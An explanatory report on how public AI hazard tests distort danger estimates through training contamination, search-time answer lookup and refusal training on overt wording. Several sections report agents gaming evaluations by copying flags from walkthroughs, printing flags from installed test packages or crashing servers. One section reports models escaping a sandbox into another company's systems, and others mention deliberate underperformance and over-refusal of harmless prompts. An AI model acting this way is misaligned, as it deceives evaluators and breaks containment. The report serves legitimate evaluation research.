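# Whether publishing AI hazard tests makes them overstate or understate danger

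## What hazard tests measure and how publication changes their scores

A hazard test is a standard test of how dangerous an AI model is. Some hazard tests check whether a model has harmful knowledge or abilities, such as the ability to troubleshoot an experiment with a dangerous virus or break into a server. Others check whether the protections around a model work, such as whether it refuses to help a user commit a crime. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers run both kinds, and the results influence whether a developer releases a model and with what restrictions. Many of the tests are public, so anyone can download the questions, and often the answers. This lets other people repeat a result and compare models on the same terms, but it also means a model may have been exposed to the questions before it is tested.

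Publishing a hazard test can make AI look too dangerous or too safe, depending on the kind of test. If a virology quiz and its answer key leak into the text on which a developer trains its next model, the model may answer some of the questions from memory, which raises its score and makes it look more dangerous than it is. If a list of harmful requests leaks and the developer trains the model to refuse them, the model may refuse nearly everything on the list but still fulfil similar requests that are not on it. Its score rises here too, but the model looks safer than it is. People also disagree about which of the two errors is worse.

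The cause in both cases is public exposure, meaning that a test's items, its answers or close descriptions of them are available to developers, included in the training data or accessible to the model during the test.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and the arguments that rest on them

The virology quiz is a capability test, and a high score means more danger. Cybench, a real capability test, is a set of hacking challenges from past competitions for human contestants. In each challenge, the model has to exploit vulnerable software or search through files to find a secret string (the "flag") and submit it.

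The list of requests is a safeguard test, and a good result on it means less danger. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind from the industry body MLCommons. The test sends a chatbot single prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to indiscriminate weapons. A group of specialised language models sorts the replies into violating and non-violating, people check a small percentage, and the totals become a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The test has a hidden set of prompts and a separate practice set. Besides refusal, developers can try a safeguard called unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. A test of this safeguard has to show that the knowledge is gone.

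A score matters because of the argument it supports. Some developers have expressed interest in writing that argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the two main versions for AI misuse.

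An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" and applies it to hacking. The developer first picks a way harm could occur, such as a person with no technical training using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that serve as proxies for that skill, such as capture-the-flag challenges like those in Cybench, and runs the model on them. If the model does no better than a cybersecurity apprentice would, the developer can use the result as evidence of inability. According to the paper, developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated, for the systems of the time.

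This argument rests entirely on a low score, which is weak evidence even when nobody has seen the questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one public hacking test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Exposure of the questions also weakens the lower bound, because a correct answer is little evidence of ability if the model copied it.

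When the inability argument fails, a developer can use the safeguard argument, which holds that a capable model is safe because its protections stop misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that capability tests have shown would, without safeguards, give real help towards a large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to get round the protections, tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer then feeds these times into a further model to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would deter. One condition is that the developer does not train on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that would also happen after release. Otherwise the safeguards would work only against this red team's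 methods. If the requests came from a fixed public list, there would be no assurance that the developer had not trained on them.

Exposure therefore works against a developer who makes the inability argument and helps one who makes the safeguard argument. The inflated virology score makes evaluators more likely to judge a safe model dangerous (a false alarm), and the inflated refusal score makes them more likely to judge a dangerous model safe (a miss). These errors differ in how much harm they cause.

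### Three routes from publication to a changed score

The best-known route is contamination, in which test items or answers enter a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other because she had the answer key. An examiner could not distinguish them by their marks alone, and outsiders usually cannot inspect an AI model's training data to check for leaked answers. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by adding test items to the training data on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one by Jiang and colleagues, who trained the small model GPT-2 from scratch three times: on ordinary text, on the same text plus the questions from four tests, and on the same text plus questions and answers.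 Contaminated training clearly raised performance on all of the tests, but the relation between how often the leaked items appeared and how well the model did was U-shaped. Filtering the training data for exact copies is a poor defence because it misses reworded items. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's performance to the level of GPT-4, a far larger system.

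Practice on similar questions is harder to classify. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen three school mathematics problems and may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can solve the next by pattern matching. Such practice spoils a test of reasoning but may not spoil a hazard test, since a model that has worked through thousands of virology questions may simply know more virology, and then its higher score is not an error. Similarly, a model may have read the published papers on which a secret quiz is based. Angulo and colleagues count this as contamination that secrecy cannot prevent, but if the concern is what a model knows, knowledge from the papers counts. The score is clearly wrong only when the model has the answer to an item without the knowledge behind it.

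Search-time contamination happens when a model finds a test's answers while taking the test, either online or in the test environment. The answers don't have to be in the training data, so it can affect a model that is older than the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave agents that could search the web questions from three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent dropped its own calculation and submitted the answer it had found. When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

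Later measurements suggest that old and popular tests fare worse. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of leak: the search finds the address of a page that hosts the test, the text of the question or its source article, or the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, a medical exam set from 2022, the agent tested could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% right where it had found the answer, against 84.4% where it had found only an address. The effect on an overall score was much smaller, at most 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-written questions. That figure is uncertain because it comes from 149 questions and assumes that the contaminated and clean ones are equally hard.

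The same behaviour occurs in real hacking tests, though rarely. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found models fetching online walkthroughs of Cybench challenges. They report that this produced a successful answer in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Only OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5 succeeded this way, and GPT-5 did so more often. CAISI also found a solution left in a configuration file that the models could access, so an agent can find an answer without the internet.

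In extreme cases, this kind of cheating hardly overstates danger. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts conflict on whether the break-in reached an answer key. Either way, a model that can break out of a hacking test has shown the ability the test is meant to measure.

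Search-time contamination has no close counterpart on a refusal test, because there is no answer to look up. At most, a search could show that the request comes from a known list, which would let the model identify its situation as a test. This test recognition raises separate problems.

The remaining route requires no leaked items, because a test becomes an optimization target when developers try to improve its score, even if they never train on its questions. Suppose a developer runs twenty candidate versions of a model on a public list of harmful requests, without training on any of them, and releases the version that refuses most. Part of that version's lead is luck with those particular requests and will not carry over to others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which an evaluator repeatedly queries the same held-out questions and so passes information about the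 test to the model.

Developers can also optimize for the style of a test. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two public lists of harmful requests, and finds them full of phrases that few real criminals would use, such as "commit identity theft" or "step-by-step instructions". A model trained to refuse at such phrases will score well on both lists but may still answer a harmful request put in neutral words. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and finds this pattern in research on both capability scores and safety scores, but does not claim a common cause. Some evaluators respond by withholding their questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) publishes its standards and validation method but not its prompts, on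 the grounds that vendors would optimize for them.

### A simple model of the inflation

A short formula shows how much a leak can move a score. Let *a* be the model's score on fresh items, meaning items of the same kind and difficulty that neither the model nor its developer can have seen. Let *m* be the share of the public items that the model has memorised, and assume that memorisation has nothing to do with difficulty. The model gets every memorised item right and the others at its usual rate, so its public score *S* is

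S = m + (1 − m)a = a + m(1 − a).

A model that would get 60% on new virology questions (a = 0.60) takes a public 100-question quiz after memorising the answers to 25 of the questions (m = 0.25). It gets those 25 right, plus 60% of the other 75, which is 45. Its public score is therefore 0.70, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The same arithmetic can also make a test understate danger. Suppose a model would refuse 70% of fresh harmful requests, and its developer has trained it to refuse 80 of the 100 requests on a public list. It refuses those 80 and 70% of the other 20, which is 14, so its public score is 0.94 (a = 0.70, m = 0.80). The model appears to comply with 6% of harmful requests, but it would comply with 30% of fresh ones.

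The numbers are invented, and the larger *m* in the refusal example represents deliberate training rather than an accidental leak. For any value of *m*, the inflation, m(1 − a), is largest for a model that would do badly on fresh items. A model that only guesses on a quiz with four options per question scores 0.25, and memorising a quarter of the items raises its score to about 0.44. A model that already scores 0.95 would gain little more than 0.01 from the same leak. The formula can be rearranged as m = (S − a)/(1 − a), so anyone who writes fresh items and compares the two scores can calculate how much memorisation would explain the gap. This gives a rough value for *m* even when the gap comes from search or optimization and the model has memorised nothing.

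The assumption about difficulty is strong. The model's score would stay at 0.60 if it would have answered all 25 memorised virology questions correctly anyway, and would rise to 0.85 if it would have missed them all. The uneven effect of repetition in the GPT-2 experiments also suggests that a model does not reliably reproduce everything in its training data.

A more serious omission is that the formula only allows exposure to raise the score, so *S* can never fall below *a*. But a developer can also train a model to do worse on a capability test, which is the aim of unlearning. If the training removes the answers to the public questions but leaves most of the surrounding knowledge in place, the model scores lower on the public questions than on fresh ones, and the test makes it look safer than it is. This matters a lot for WMDP, a public quiz on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical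 and cyber attacks, because researchers use it both to measure danger and as a training target for unlearning.

### Where people disagree

One view is that inflated capability scores are a safe error, because they lead people to guard a model more closely than it needs. Another is that public safeguard tests are the real problem, because protections can score well on them but fail on requests that aren't in the test, which hides the danger. A third view, which disagrees with the first, is that inflated danger scores protect nobody, because they don't show which models are dangerous or strengthen any model's protections.

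## The case that inflated capability scores err on the side of caution

The argument that inflated capability scores err on the side of caution assumes that publishing a hazard test can only raise a model's score, and that a developer needs a low score to justify release on the grounds that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. If both assumptions are true, publication can make a safe model fail the test but cannot help a dangerous one pass.

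Suppose evaluators treat a model as dangerous when its score reaches a threshold *T*. As before, *S* is the model's score on the public items and *a* is its score on fresh ones. The first premise is that *S* is never below *a*. If a model passes, *S* is below *T*, so *a* is too, and the model would also have passed on fresh items. The only possible error is a false alarm, in which *a* is below *T* but *S* is not.

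The formula for *S* also shows how big a leak has to be to cause a false alarm. The share of memorised items must reach

m = (T − a)/(1 − a).

With a threshold of 0.50, a model that would score 0.40 on fresh items sets off a false alarm once it has memorised about 17% of the public items, while a model that would score 0.20 has to memorise about 38%. Small leaks therefore cause false alarms only for models already close to the threshold.

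Even if the argument works, passing a test doesn't show that a model is safe. A low score on leaked items shows only that the model would also score low on fresh items with the same tools, and better tools can raise a score a great deal, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. For this reason, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight OpenAI models, describes its results as likely lower bounds. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protections must cover at least the abilities a test has demonstrated and go further by an unknown amount.

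### Where the argument appears

Ho and Berg (2025) come closest to stating this case explicitly in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They examined how eight AI developers test for biological risk and found that publicly described question sets were the most common method. They treat a low score on these tests as a good sign that the model adds little risk, but call a high score "highly ambiguous".

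Ho and Berg argue that a quiz leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, so a model can do well on it and still be of little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. They don't apply this argument to contamination, but it extends naturally to exposed tests, because a leaked answer key would also let a model do well without the ability.

Hazard tests can provide reassurance only while some models still do poorly on them. Ho and Berg found that scores on most public biology tests had quickly approached the maximum and passed those of human experts. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory procedures. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

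Some developers imply this argument by treating a low score on a public test as reassuring. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model solved 25% of Cybench's 40 challenges when given ten attempts at each. The comparison models solved between 17% and 27%, and the report presents these low rates as a sign that frontier models are limited at professional-level hacking. Cybench and many walkthroughs of its challenges were already online, which makes the low score more convincing if exposure can only raise scores.

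Documents that openly discuss contamination tend to treat it as a flaw in the test. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss for hacking to see what an attacker could get out of the model, and the training data included the university-level challenges from its own test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* leaves out that version's results on those challenges. If inflated scores err on the side of caution, those results could have been worth reporting, because a low score on challenges the model had trained on would be unusually strong evidence of inability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) calls it critical to keep test items out of training data, and recommends writing new tests or heavily disguising old ones. Anthropic has entered its model Claude in live hacking competitions, where the company can be sure the answers were not in the training data.

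A defender of the argument could still welcome inflated scores as a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises policymakers to treat capability results as lower bounds and to keep conservative margins, and an inflated score provides a kind of margin. But for any given leak, that margin is smallest for the most capable models.

### What a high score leads to

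The second premise matched OpenAI's practice in early 2025. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the "High" threshold in all three risk categories it tracked. This was an inability argument, and scores above the threshold would have undermined it.

The premise became less accurate with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in those fields and in cybersecurity.

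A high score therefore no longer has to prevent a release, but it can oblige the developer to add protections. A false alarm is then less harmful, because it leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than a shelved product. The safe-side argument still holds in a weaker form: leaked answers cannot help a dangerous model avoid safeguards. This is only useful if evaluators believe the high score and don't dismiss it as contamination. The score also doesn't show whether the safeguards work. That takes separate safeguard tests, and exposure makes those understate danger.

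Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-known case of a developer responding to high scores with caution. The company activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional", because the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger. They consider the decision largely justified, even though they don't think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI models could help amateurs to build biological weapons. They also suggest that Anthropic acted partly because high scores were ambiguous.

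It is less clear that public tests had much to do with it. Ho and Berg count ten biology evaluations of Opus 4. Three were red-teaming exercises or trials of how much the model helped people, four had closed questions or automatic grading, two needed grading by hand, and one was hard to classify. The contents list of Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a trial on acquiring biological weapons, long virology tasks and an exercise in evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

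The clearest example of a test on that list with public questions is a subset of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. Only the method of the virology test is public, and its question writers tried to avoid questions whose answers are online. Leaked answers could therefore have inflated only a small part of this evidence, although nobody outside Anthropic can say how much weight each test carried. Ho and Berg note that the decision process was rather opaque. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer may respond cautiously to high scores it cannot interpret, but not that exposure to the questions produced those scores.

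### How large the inflation is

Most of the direct evidence from hazard tests comes from hacking. CAISI found in its old Cybench logs that online answers and walkthroughs had produced only three of GPT-5's solutions and one of o3's. The logs covered 40 tasks, which CAISI had run a different number of times for each model. Every model tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of a challenge, but none succeeded.

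These figures are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed some cases. Even so, other faults in hacking tests seem to matter more. Hamin and Edelman report that in 4.8% of logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, the model succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this.

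A larger audit of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four public hacking tests. They reconstructed each attempt from its log, and two language models judged whether a real attack on the target came before the flag first appeared. Security researchers checked a sample of the verdicts and reviewed the cases where the flag first appeared in a model's own reasoning.

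The models recovered 1,056 flags, about 73% of them through an attack confirmed in the log. Another 11% came from valid reasoning without a visible attack. Only 17 flags, or 1.6%, involved recall or an online lookup. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the organisers' public write-up. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory.

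A much larger group of 151 flags came from challenges that exposed the flag directly, for example in a file the model could read. Publication did not cause these, because a secret challenge with the same fault would also expose its flag. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by a visible attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%.

The figure of 17 probably misses some of the effect of publication, because if a model remembers the method from a walkthrough and carries it out, the log shows a genuine attack. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the test is for. A model that can carry out a published attack on a real target is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw, though it may be unable to find a new flaw.

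Comparing scores on public and new challenges doesn't require spotting each leak, and it suggests a bigger effect. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. It also entered the models in five live competitions in 2025, which had no published solutions. The average success rate was 14.4% on the public challenges and 6.3% on the live ones.

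If the two sets were equally hard, memorising about 9% of the public challenges would explain the gap. The competitions have broadly similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive. When they told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning, not prior knowledge of the challenge, success on the public set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute much of this drop to contamination. But the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, so even an uncontaminated model might have scored lower.

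Web access had a stronger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a search tool, its success rate on the public challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. One agent installed the test's software package and printed the flag from it. The gain was about 62 extra solutions across the three models, so copying could account for nearly all of it. Lee and colleagues designed the agent to begin each challenge with a web search, which may be why they found so much more cheating than CAISI did.

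*AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 code-breaking challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that didn't. Models tended to do worse on those with solutions, the opposite of what would be expected if published solutions raised scores. The challenges with solutions may have been harder, in which case any benefit from the solutions was too small to make up for the difference.

#### Evidence from general tests

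The other measurements come from tests that don't measure hazards. They show how much leaks can inflate a score, but not how much leaks have inflated any particular judgement of danger.

The agents that Han and colleagues tested from the search company Perplexity found answers on Hugging Face for so few questions that the leak changed the overall score by less than half a point. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. But answers could leak through other websites, and scores on two of the three tests also fell when Han and colleagues excluded web pages published after the test.

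Contamination of training data can be much more extensive. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

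They then marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated the scores on 20 tests of subjects such as coding, mathematics and science. Tencent's Hy3-preview lost 1.3 points on average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 1.5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 lost 5.0 and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash lost 16.6, falling from first place among the four models to last. ERNIE had reproduced 96% of the problems in one coding test and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a school science quiz.

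These losses don't measure inflation exactly, because a model might have answered some of the leaked items correctly anyway. ERNIE's score works out at about 97% on the OpenBookQA questions it did not reproduce. Either it had memorised those too, or it could already answer most of the quiz and gained little from the leak. The method cannot distinguish these explanations. It can also miss memorised items, because it doesn't count paraphrases and the model may not reproduce everything it has memorised.

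Publishing a test does not always inflate scores. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, has a public part and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, the two parts gave almost the same estimates of ability, with a correlation of about 0.97 and no clear case of a model that did better only on the public part. But GIM is new and has had little time to leak, so older tests may show more inflation.

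The same comparison on a biology hazard test would be more useful than any of these results, and LAB-Bench could provide it because it also has private questions. There is some reason to expect biology scores to be more inflated than hacking scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that solutions become exponentially harder to memorise as they get longer. A multiple-choice answer is only a few words long, whereas a hacking challenge usually takes many steps, even though the final flag is short.

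### When exposure lowers a capability score

The first premise holds best when answers leak by accident and nobody changes the model or the test in response. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that models trained on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics test performed better on the test as contamination increased. But fine-tuning them afterwards on the practice problems that accompany the test could raise or lower their performance, depending on how contaminated they were. Later training can therefore change the size of the inflation, though the experiments don't show that a contaminated model can end up below a clean one. Most models go through such training before release.

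Memorisation can lower a model's score when evaluators alter a familiar task. Qin and colleagues describe a report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model whose output often included grading rules found only in the hidden part of a coding test. When someone edited a task to contradict one of those rules, the model kept following the old rule. It failed because it had memorised the test, so its score on the edited task would understate its ability.

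In a related experiment, Qin and colleagues gave two models modified versions of 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing an unfair advantage or from harder tasks, and neither would make the new scores too low. Still, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends disguising old items as one remedy, and an evaluator who did this to a public hacking challenge could underestimate a model that had memorised the original.

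Refusals can also lower a capability score. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes "soft refusals" by gpt-oss-120b on Cybench, in which the model suggested general strategies but didn't take the steps to solve the challenge. Its score may reflect these refusals as well as inability. Nothing suggests that exposure caused them, but developers can use public test questions to train a model to refuse similar requests, or as targets for unlearning. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it.

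Even if leaks never lower a model's score, inflated scores can understate danger when evaluators compare models with each other instead of using a fixed threshold. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports hacking performance comparable to o3's, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares its model with three others. Suppose an older model would solve 20% of fresh challenges but scores 30% on the public ones because of leaks. A new model that has seen none of the challenges also scores 30%. The two look equally dangerous, but the new model would still solve 30% of fresh challenges, so the older model's inflated score makes a more dangerous model look acceptable.

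This can only happen if contamination differs between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that inflation was largely uniform across widely used public models on standard tests. Its method was calibrated on fairly small models and cannot detect contamination that all the models share. ERNIE's fall from first place to last is a clear exception, so an evaluator who relies on a comparison would have to check both models for leaks.

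## The case that public refusal tests make models look safer

The case against public refusal tests is that developers have had years to train against the same few lists of harmful requests. Models now refuse almost everything on those lists, yet many still help when the same requests are reworded. A developer can therefore cite a good score as evidence that its safeguards work, even if the model is still easy to misuse.

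### How a refusal test works

A refusal test is a list of requests that a model should turn down, such as a request for a tutorial on identity theft. An evaluator sends each request to the model, classifies the reply, and reports either the share of refusals or the share of harmful answers. The best-known lists are short. AdvBench has 520 requests, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). StrongREJECT takes 25 of its requests directly from AdvBench. More than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives, according to *Intent Laundering*, by Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter.

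The simplest way to classify a reply is to compare its opening with a set of stock refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) does this to measure how often models refuse harmless questions, and counts a reply with a matching opening as a refusal whatever comes after it. On a harmful request, the same rule would count a reply as a refusal even if the model apologised and then helped.

Other evaluators use a language model as the judge. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) runs two judges over the same replies to HarmBench and StrongREJECT. LlamaGuard classifies each reply as safe or unsafe, and WildGuard classifies it as a refusal or not. A model can give a vague, harmless answer without refusing, so a low refusal rate does not always mean a high rate of unsafe replies. Disagreement between judges over individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements, according to work by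 Messing cited in MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026).

### How test prompts reach safety training

A developer can take a public list of harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and train on the pairs. MLCommons notes that many developers have policies against training on test data, but that even they struggle to keep it out of their enormous datasets. An accidental leak probably matters less here than it does for a quiz with an answer key, because a list of harmful requests doesn't by itself teach the model to refuse them.

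Deliberate use of these tests in training is more of a concern, and researchers treat it as normal. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes safety benchmarks as both evaluation tools and practical resources for improving safety through training, much as WMDP serves as both a measure of danger and a target for unlearning.

The wording of a test can spread even if nobody trains on its items. To build their own test of dangerous scientific requests, Jiang, Ma and colleagues took templates from AdvBench and replaced the keywords with scientific terms. A developer who wrote training prompts this way would teach the model AdvBench's style without using any of its requests. Golchin and Wetter identified the overt phrases by studying public lists, then found that every model they tested depended on such phrases, whoever had developed it. They infer that developers' internal tests and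 safety training probably rely on similar wording, but this is a guess, since they had no access to the training data.

### What a refusing model may have learned

A model may refuse a request on a public list because it has memorised that request, because it has learned to refuse certain words, or because it can tell that an answer would help someone do harm. The model gets the same score on the list in all three cases, but each explanation predicts different behaviour on requests outside it. Kaur calls refusing particular formulations "behavioral safety" and robustly avoiding harm "structural safety".

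| What the model has learned | Request on the public list | New harmful request, overt wording | New harmful request, neutral wording | Harmless request, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listed requests | Refuses | May comply | May comply | Answers |
| Surface cues | Refuses | Refuses | May comply | May refuse |
| To recognise harm | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Real models are mixtures of these. The last column is the easiest to test because it requires no new harmful requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 340 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words, along with 240 harmful ones for comparison. A model that refuses many of the harmless prompts is probably reacting to the words.

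Ordinary refusal tests can't detect whether a model also refuses harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports on a model that, after safety training, refused about 85% of toxic prompts but also about 41% of harmless ones. The pattern seems to be general. *BioTIER* (2026) cites OR-Bench, a comparison of 32 models that found a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones.

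A model can learn to refuse based on surface cues even if its developer never used a public test. A developer that had never seen AdvBench could write its own blunt training requests and end up with a model that refuses blunt requests and few others. AdvBench would still overstate that model's safety, but not because it was published.

### What happens without the overt wording

Golchin and Wetter first compared numerical representations of each request's meaning to measure how similar the requests in each list were. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. When looser matches also counted as duplicates, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Removing near-duplicates left 207 AdvBench requests. HarmBench was less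 repetitive, and they used all 200 requests in its standard set.

Repeated prompts make a good score less informative. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful replies to similar prompts is very likely below 0.57%, or about one in 174. If AdvBench contains only 207 distinct requests, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.4%, or one in 70. If the developer has trained on the list, a perfect score sets no limit on the harmful-reply rate for requests outside it. Repetition also makes training on the list more effective, because a model that has learned to refuse one request will probably refuse its near-copies.

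Golchin and Wetter then tested ten models on the original requests and on versions rewritten to remove the overt wording but keep the same harmful purpose. On average, the models gave harmful help with 3.86% of the original AdvBench requests and 87.54% of the revised ones. The averages were 10.55% and 79.10% on HarmBench, and 3.54% and 88.06% on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design the experiment. A language model judged the replies. It counted a reply to an original request as harmful if it was unsafe, but a reply to a revised request also had to be of practical use.

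Compliance rose sharply for every model. On AdvBench, Gemini 3 Pro's rate went from 1.93% to 82.61% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 2.42% to 79.71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with none of the original requests but with 95.65% of the revised ones, the highest rate of the ten models. Its perfect score on the public list therefore did not predict its performance on the revised requests.

Memorisation alone is an unlikely explanation. If the score is the share of requests that did not lead to harmful help, and the revised requests show how the models would do on fresh items, then by the formula for inflation the models would need to have memorised about 96% of the AdvBench requests and 87% of the HarmBench ones. A developer could achieve that by training on both lists, but the developers of all ten models are unlikely to have done so. The models more plausibly learned to refuse a style of request.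 Golchin and Wetter similarly conclude that overt wording drives most refusals.

### Guardrail models on new prompts

Many developers also run a guardrail model, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best performer on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

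These figures need some adjustment because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through therefore scores much lower on the new set, even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. We can estimate the drop on harmful prompts alone from the accuracy figures Young gives for harmful and harmless prompts, but only as a range, because it depends on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guardrail got right.

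| Guardrail model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Reported drop (points) | Estimated drop on harmful prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

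The adjustment makes little difference to the three strongest guardrails, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop nearly disappears. That guardrail caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set.

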